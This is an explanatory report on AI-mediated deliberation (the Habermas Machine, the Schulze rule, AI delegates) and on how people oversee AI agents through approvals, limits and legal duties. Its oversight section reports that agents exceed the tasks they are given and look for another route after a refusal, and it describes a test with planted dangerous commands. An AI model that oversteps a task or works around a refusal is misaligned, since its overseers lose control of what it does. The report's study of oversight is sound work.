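| 6 | People criticise that statement in private, and the system drafts and selects new versions | Both |
| 7 | People rank the new versions, then choose between the old winner and the new one | Their own |

The second model learned from rankings that earlier participants had made. For each person, it gives every draft a score *r*, and it treats the chance that she prefers draft 1 to draft 2 as

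e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)).

If two drafts have scores of 2 and 1, for example, there is a 73% chance that she prefers the first. The system then ranks the drafts for her by score and treats that ranking as her vote.

### Choosing a winner with the Schulze rule

The system combines the rankings using a rule that Markus Schulze devised. Suppose nine residents rank three statements. Statement A would prioritize evening classes, B would prioritize youth sport, and C would split the money evenly.

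| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B six to three, B beats C seven to two, and C beats A five to four. Every statement loses to another, so pairwise majorities alone can't pick a winner.

The Schulze rule also counts chains of wins, and each chain is only as strong as its weakest win. C beats A directly with five votes, but A beats B with six and B beats C with seven. The chain from A to C therefore has a strength of six, which ranks A above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of six and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only five, so A wins overall.

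The rule suits drafts by a language model because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. If people could name only their favourite, supporters of evening classes might divide their votes between two versions of the same statement and lose to a less popular one.

### When a prediction replaces a vote

Suppose the nine rankings were predictions, and the model got the last two residents' first choice, C, right but reversed their second and third choices. B would then win, beating A by five to four and C by seven to two. Mistakes about two people's lower preferences would have changed the result, and the residents might never see statement A.

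In the experiments, people had some protection because they ranked several surviving statements themselves and could criticise the winner. If an organiser saves time by showing them only one statement, it is chosen by predicted votes, and people can only accept or reject it.

The predictions may also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, warns that the model could misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing people their predicted preferences and letting them correct mistakes. That would help, but few residents would want to check 16 rankings. The foundation could instead show each resident the two drafts that came closest to winning and ask which she prefers.

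### What the experiments found

The study by Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants in all. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups, trained one member of each as a mediator, and paid that person a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

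The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Speed is the more practical advantage, since the system took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

Criticism improved the statements. In the three main experiments, people preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, people preferred revisions that drew on their criticisms to revisions that didn't, so they weren't just favouring the latest version.

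Agreement within groups also rose. The researchers measured it as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, which widened by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides turns a three-to-two split into four-to-one, which widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person changing sides in one of every five groups. Agreement didn't rise in another experiment, where people only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

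Majorities gained more often than minorities did, but the system's statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Participants met for an hour a week for three weeks to discuss nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, but nobody checked whether participants' new opinions rested on better information.

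### Objections to mediated agreement

Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one didn't. The sample documentation in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that the library is about to close, the system may write an excellent statement based on that mistake.

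Participants also never talk to one another. Writing in private protects shy members from loud ones, but it prevents them from questioning each other or finding out that they like each other. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support human relationships in deliberation. Those relationships probably matter more when a town has to live with the decision than when a group is choosing a slogan.

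Another objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe, is that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a machine that optimises for endorsement may work against the kind of discussion he valued. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair. This defence is reasonable if the statement makes clear who disagrees about what, because an openly divided group is better than a statement that everyone accepts because it avoids the difficult question.

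This danger grows with the size of the group. The experiments covered groups of up to five, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that larger groups might get short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included any that nobody had expressed.

One proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one statement. Residents could read the statement at each level and see where their objection disappeared. But if each summary has an 80% chance of keeping an objection that one table raised, the objection has only a 51% chance of reaching the final statement. The layered version still needs a real trial.

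### Guarantees of representation

In a divided town, one statement may not suit anybody very well. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) instead proposes a short list of statements, called a slate, that meets a formal standard of representation. For 1,000 residents and five statements, the standard works like this:

1. Assign every resident to one statement on the slate, with 200 residents for each.
2. Look for a group of at least 200 residents who would all prefer the same other statement by a clear standard: every one of them would rate it at or above some level, and every one would rate her assigned statement below that level.
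3. If there is no such group, the slate passes. If there is one, try a different assignment. The slate fails if every assignment leaves such a group.

Suppose 200 residents would each rate "keep the swimming pool open" at least eight out of ten, but would rate their assigned statements no higher than seven. They have a fair complaint, so the assignment fails. A longer slate allows smaller minorities to make this complaint. A group of 150 is too small when the slate has five statements but large enough when it has seven, because the minimum size is then 143.

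The proof covers statements that nobody has written yet and ratings that nobody has given. A language model has to generate the statements and predict the ratings, so the guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions.

The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), explains why the assignment has to be balanced. Suppose 900 residents want evening classes and 100 don't. A slate with one statement for and one against gives every resident a statement they like, but readers would think the town was evenly split. A balanced assignment requires the space given to an opinion to reflect how many people hold it.

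These methods treat minorities differently. A united tenth of the residents can nearly veto a statement under the Polis score, but gets about a tenth of the space on a balanced slate. The choice depends on the foundation's purpose. It might want the Polis score when it looks for a project that nobody will resent, and a balanced slate when it reports what the town thinks.

### AI delegates

All these systems still need people to write or vote. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) explores removing that need by giving each citizen a personal AI agent that learns her preferences and could vote for her. The researchers trained six language models to predict political preferences collected from people during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) likens such an agent to a lawyer, who acts for a client and can read technical material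 that the client can't.

For residents too busy to answer every question, an imperfect delegate might be better than no representation. If the foundation asked residents 20 questions a year and each took 15 minutes, answering them all would take five hours. Retired people with free evenings might do it, but a nurse with two children probably wouldn't.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that tries this. An agent interviews its user and writes notes about her views. It can then join discussions without her, write an opinion in her name, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The site picks the winner using the Schulze rule. The user can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows her one thing her agent has done that may misrepresent her.

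By the time of the report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means the same in meaning) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user didn't make her agent's opinions more distinctive.

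Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may already have had more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate. But the identical openings suggest that the agents' opinions often reflected the language model's usual output on a subject.

Only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website's own system and had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but many had probably never looked at them. When a user corrected her notes, the change applied only to future opinions, not to ones already submitted.

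Mistakes that all the delegates share are particularly dangerous. Suppose 520 residents support a night bus and 480 oppose it. If their delegates misread 5% of each side, the errors nearly cancel and the bus still wins, by 518 to 482. If a quirk of the model makes the delegates misread 5% of supporters but no opponents, 26 votes change sides and the bus loses by 494 to 506. Adding more delegates with the same quirk doesn't help.

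Even perfect delegates would leave out an important part of deliberation, which is that people can change their minds. A resident who discusses the night bus may change hers when she learns that the hospital's cleaners finish work at midnight, but her delegate can only use what she thought before. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of discussions. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their users are mostly absent during the deliberation, and leave open whether delegates can offer more than a count of existing preferences.

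The foundation would do better to invite a random sample of 200 residents and pay them for their time than to count 2,000 delegates' votes. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points, and its members can hear evidence and argue. Some people will refuse the invitation, and residents outside the sample have to accept being represented by strangers, but those strangers will at least be thinking about the question. Delegates could still tell people which questions affect them and draft opinions for them to edit, but the foundation should count only the votes that people have approved themselves.

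### Rules for a town consultation

Before inviting anyone, the foundation should publish what the result can change. For example, residents might decide how much need counts relative to track record, while the panel still chooses the grants. The foundation should also publish its rule for removing statements, and the removed statements unless they are abusive or reveal private information.

Every sentence of a summary should link to the statements behind it and show how many people in each group supported them. A resident who reads that the town wants something done about teenagers can then open the link and see that the statements propose a youth club and a curfew. Links show whether a sentence has support but not what the summary leaves out, so someone should also pick 30 of the original statements at random and check whether the summary covers each one. If the summary leaves out 10% of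 all the statements, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing.

Minority views should appear next to the main result, with the size of the group that holds them. The people who disagree should approve the wording of their objection, because a model designed to find wide agreement may soften it. For the night bus, the interface might print "eight of the ten residents in this group did not support it, mainly because of noise" directly below the 82%.

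Finally, after everyone has had a chance to propose changes, people should vote on the exact words the foundation will adopt. The ballot needs at least one serious alternative and a "none of these" option, since a vote on a single machine-written statement mostly measures whether people find it acceptable. If the foundation changes the wording afterwards, even to make it clearer, it should hold another vote.

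## Approving machine proposals in large numbers

Suppose the foundation has made its awards and gives the job of running them to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps and can operate other software. The agent pays expense claims, answers applicants' emails and updates the records. Each week it proposes 300 actions, and an administrator clicks "approve" or "reject" for each one instead of comparing options. An insurance clerk with a queue of claims has much the same job, as does a programmer whose coding agent repeatedly needs approval to run commands.

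### The attention budget

Reviewing 300 proposals at two minutes each takes ten hours. If the administrator has two hours, she gets 24 seconds for each. Checking a single sum in the library's budget took half a minute, so she doesn't have time to verify even one fact. She can see whether a proposal looks normal, but a payment to the wrong bank account usually looks normal too.

She could instead spend two minutes on each of 60 proposals. Someone then has to choose the 60 and decide what happens to the other 240.

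### How people answer permission requests

Some of the best figures come from coding agents, because their developers can count how often users approve or reject a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

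A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, even if they haven't spotted any danger.

A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

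Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than programmers at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

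Carefully reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't seem to make people much less likely to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers were self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

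The request itself is often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of mishaps with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The administrator would have the same trouble with "Update payee record 1182", but she would know what to check if the request read "Send the choir's £400 to a new bank account".

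People also approve more freely with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues add that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so some may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

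Some people approve requests without much review because they are tired. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Any system that learns from past approvals what to allow in future may wrongly treat these clicks as preferences.

### When output outgrows review

Reviewers can fall behind even when each of them works harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

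Pull requests eventually reached 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. As we would expect if their attention was limited, reviewers kept doing as much careful reviewing as they had time for and approved most of the extra work with just a click.

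A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since good code may need no comment. The company's code also did not get visibly worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so the lost reviews may have contributed little, or the automated ones may have replaced them. He and his colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures could miss faults that take longer to surface.

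Human review may hold up better in open projects run by AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that about 80% of pull requests there with no trace of AI had a human review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

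### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agent designs damage the abilities that oversight needs. An overseer has to know the task, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert. Doing the work herself used to keep her in practice, but now the agent does it and produces text faster than she can read. She is therefore least prepared when a rare failure requires her to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

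Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could compound. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make later approvals even less careful. Their position paper presents this as a risk and reports no experiment of its own.

A very small study shows how attention can lapse. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated hard while planning the task with the agent. Two looked away from the laptop while it worked, and another said "I'm not reading all of that" when the output appeared. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain the first one. The question about the number of functions may exaggerate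 the problem, because you can use a working script without knowing the answer. Not understanding the code matters more if the engineer is supposed to be checking it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions while its plan is still running. This is their reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They accept that better screens would help, but do not accept that a screen can cure exhaustion after hours of approvals.

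A more practical reply is that people are approving too many things. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy, though they may disagree about whether it is enough.

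Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of sending fewer actions to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every danger until she reaches her capacity, *C*. After that, her chance of catching one at review number *n* is

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*),

with a minimum of 0.2. If her capacity is 25, she catches 60% of dangers at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. When the system sent her all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions never reached her.

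Turan says that this follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that no human reviewers took part. Anthropic's testers did get worse as they reviewed more requests, which fits the assumption. But they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, whereas the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first. Sending reviewers fewer requests may slow their decline, but it won't necessarily make them read the first one.

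### Steps, plans, limits and samples

The administrator doesn't have to approve actions one at a time. There are three other places to put her judgement.

| What she does | Example | Where it works | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each step | Clicks for all 300 actions | A few serious actions | She stops reading |
| Approves a plan | Edits the agent's plan for the week | Catching misunderstandings early | The agent departs from the plan |
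| Sets limits in advance | Bars payments above £500 | Actions nobody wants | She puts off the decision |
| Reviews samples afterwards | Checks ten finished actions | Frequent actions that she can undo | The harm is permanent |

Plans seem to hold people's attention better than single steps do. Claude Code's users pushed back on plans far more often, and Catalan's engineers were most engaged at the planning stage. A plan can't settle everything, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, participants' agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal. Reviewing the log afterwards is an imperfect safeguard, because people in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors with large effects.

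Software can enforce limits set in advance however tired the administrator is, but people may not set any. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions over a day, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

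One group approved each action by hand. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model refers some | Rules in advance |
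| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked actions beyond the task | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests came, participants approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Of the 148 such actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. The "never" rules stopped 31 actions without anyone having to review them.

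Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the group with the model wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. An action "beyond the task" isn't always harmful, either. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. The study is still a good reason to ask the administrator for definite limits, such as a maximum payment, because a menu that includes "ask" lets her avoid deciding.

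### Sorting by harm and reversibility

Suppose three of the 300 proposals each week would do harm. If the administrator spends 24 seconds on each proposal and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she will stop an average of 0.4 a week. If she instead picks 60 at random, spends two minutes on each, and catches 80% of the harmful ones she reads, she will stop an average of 0.5. Slowing down hardly helps because she never sees four fifths of the proposals. But if a sorting rule puts two of the three harmful proposals among her 60, she will stop an average of 1.6.

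Most proposals can be sorted by how much harm the action would do if it were wrong and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic combines these criteria in a scale from 0 to 10 that it uses to grade incidents. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and permanent harm to a whole company scores 10. For planning reviews, it is better to judge harm and reversibility separately, because a serious mistake that the foundation can reverse by tomorrow can wait until this afternoon for a check.

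| Harm | Can she undo it? | Example | Number | What happens | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Yes | Filing a receipt | 200 | The agent acts, and she checks ten at random, at two minutes each | 20 |
| Low | No | Sending a routine email | 60 | She approves six batches, at five minutes each | 30 |
| High | Yes | Suspending a project's payments | 25 | The agent acts, and she checks each the same day, at one minute each | 25 |
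| High | No | Paying a new bank account | 15 | Nothing happens until she approves, at three minutes each | 45 |

That uses exactly 120 minutes. The 15 most dangerous proposals get three minutes each instead of 24 seconds. She has to see them before the agent acts because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, asking someone about an irreversible action after it has happened only notifies them of it.

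The drawback is that most of the 200 minor actions run with no human check. If 5% of them are faulty, a sample of ten has a 41% chance of including at least one faulty action. Over four weeks, that chance rises to 88%. She will therefore probably learn about a persistent fault within a month, while she can still undo the damage, but she will usually miss a one-off mistake.

Somebody also has to sort the proposals correctly. If the agent labels its own actions and misjudges one, it can also get wrong who should check it. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by consequences such as spending or deleting. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Simple tests that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as whether the foundation has paid this account before, are safer where they exist. The foundation also needs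 a weekly limit on total payments, since 100 harmless-looking payments of £50 come to £5,000.

If the number of dangerous proposals doubles to 30, reviewing them will take 90 minutes. The administrator can cut the other checks or leave some payments until next week. She shouldn't halve the time for each dangerous proposal, because she would then be responsible for approvals she had no time to consider.

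### Reliance and loss of skill

An allocation that is sensible in the first week may work less well a year later, because the administrator will have changed. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, were associated with growing reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola doesn't give the size of the effect in the article.

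An approval button presents the machine's answer about as directly as possible, and the administrator has good reasons to rely on that answer. If she checks 100 expense claims and finds nothing wrong, she can reasonably expect the next one to be fine. Her employer may praise her for clearing the queue, and nobody will notice the error she might have found by going slower. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make deference seem rational, so telling people to be vigilant won't achieve much while the targets stay the same.

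Loss of skill is a separate problem from loss of attention, because a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention but won't restore a forgotten skill. The American health research agency AHRQ warns that radiologists who rely on AI may gradually lose confidence or proficiency in reading scans without it. It also suggests that doctors who let software write their notes may remember less about their patients, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves. Both warnings are plausible, but AHRQ gives no measurements of how much skill anyone lost. To measure that, researchers need to test people without the machine before they start using it and again months later, ideally comparing them with colleagues who never used it.

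Losing some skills, such as mental arithmetic, matters little, but the administrator still has to be able to recognise a suspicious claim because the foundation relies on her to catch the ones the agent misses.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

The most direct remedy is for the administrator to regularly decide a few claims unaided, using the original documents while the agent hides its proposals. If she did this for 5% of the 300, the 15 cases would take half an hour, a quarter of the time she has. Five cases would take ten minutes, which she could free up by halving her sample of minor actions, and she would still decide about 250 cases a year. Comparing her answers with the agent's would also show when the two begin to diverge.

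| Remedy | How well tested |
| --- | --- |
| Regular unaided cases | Mitchell and colleagues propose them but report no trial |
| Breaks, and rotation between aided and unaided work | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, also without a trial |
| Fewer requests | Turan's simulation supports it, without human reviewers |
| Definite limits | "Never" rules worked in Yan's experiment, but few people chose them |
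| Requests that show whether she can undo the action | *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests them but gives no test of the effect |
| Her own judgement before the machine's | Experiments on single decisions gave mixed results |

The evidence is thin partly because most studies of oversight are conceptual or use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes. A foundation could run a small trial, giving half its reviewers cases to decide without the agent for six months and then testing all reviewers unaided. Planting errors in the agent's proposals could show whether the practice also helps reviewers catch its mistakes.

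Unaided cases are still worth trying before such results arrive, because they take only ten minutes a week and seem unlikely to do harm. Rotation needs more care in a small organisation. If the foundation's administrator swaps jobs every month with a colleague who has never handled an expense claim, the new reviewer will be fresher but will know less about what she is approving.

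## Responsibility and legal duties

If the agent sends the choir's £400 to a thief's bank account, the foundation's log will show that the administrator approved the payment, but not that she had 24 seconds to look at it. Several laws now require human involvement in important automated decisions, or add duties when no human is involved, but they differ on what counts as involvement.

Most of these laws wouldn't cover the panel's grants, because the applicants are organisations and the laws mainly protect individuals. They would matter if the foundation used the same software to pick a second administrator from 200 job applicants.

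### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column suggests what each could mean for the foundation's hiring.

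| What overseers must be able to do | What the software or the foundation could provide |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Its recent accuracy on similar jobs, and an alert when people start disagreeing with it more often |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A space for the manager's own judgement before she sees the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | What the score measures, the weights behind it and its range of error |
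| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that takes no more clicks or signatures than acceptance, and enough time to hire without the system |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button that also holds back any unsent rejection emails |

The duty on automation bias does little if a developer meets it with a warning. Article 14 requires only that people can "remain aware" of the tendency, and someone can be aware of it and still follow a wrong score. Asking people for a first judgement at least changes what they do, although it had mixed results in experiments. The duties also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch.

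Article 14 mostly concerns the company that supplies the system. As *EU AI Act human oversight* points out, Article 26(2) makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Even if the supplier provides an excellent override button, the foundation could fail in its duty by giving the oversight job to a temp who doesn't dare overrule the director.

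The rule is much stricter for some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so the second person shouldn't see the first one's answer. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum work on the grounds that it would be disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some systems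 already on the market get a further grace period.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

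A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having its software produce a score and someone else make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

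The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
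3. It must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases.

The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give the borrower an explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court didn't want to leave her without protection. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

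The ruling doesn't make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's account of how banks used the scores. A credit agency whose clients often lend to people with low scores might get a different result. So in the foundation's hiring, how the manager uses the ranking matters more than what the contract calls it. If she interviews the software's top ten every time and never opens the other applications, an EU court could treat the supplier's score as the decision. The foundation should therefore get the factors and weights from the supplier before it buys, so that it can explain a rejection.

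On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber over unlawful automated decisions about drivers, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had closed some permanently. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the authority accepted that Uber could have people review such decisions, but required the review to be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so the courts may still change the result.

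### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automation. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

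The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. Having someone click "approve" without reading would probably pass that test, but it wouldn't amount to meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has explained what it expects in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

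- review the decision at a point when she can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The decision-maker should consider each case individually whenever the decision is about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample. Sampling may be fine when an agent files receipts, but it wouldn't make the rejection of 100 job applicants a human decision if nobody read their applications. Designing the system isn't a substitute either, because people do that long before anyone applies. Even a panel that carefully chose its own weights would still have to consider each candidate.

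The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO contacted thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its example, a manager reads the applications the software marks green and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

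Suppose the software marks 100 of the foundation's 200 job applicants red. A manager could consider each of them for three minutes, which would take five hours. Or the foundation could tell them that the software rejected them and offer a human review. If ten ask for one and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take two and a half hours. The other 90 would get no check, but they would know that they could have had one. For factual screening questions that software answers better than people, this seems better than having a manager glance at each rejection and be responsible for it without influencing it.

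This guidance could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Act also lets ministers define in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's older advice that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the machine. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to ask for evidence that reviewers assessed the output, though it doesn't prove carelessness.

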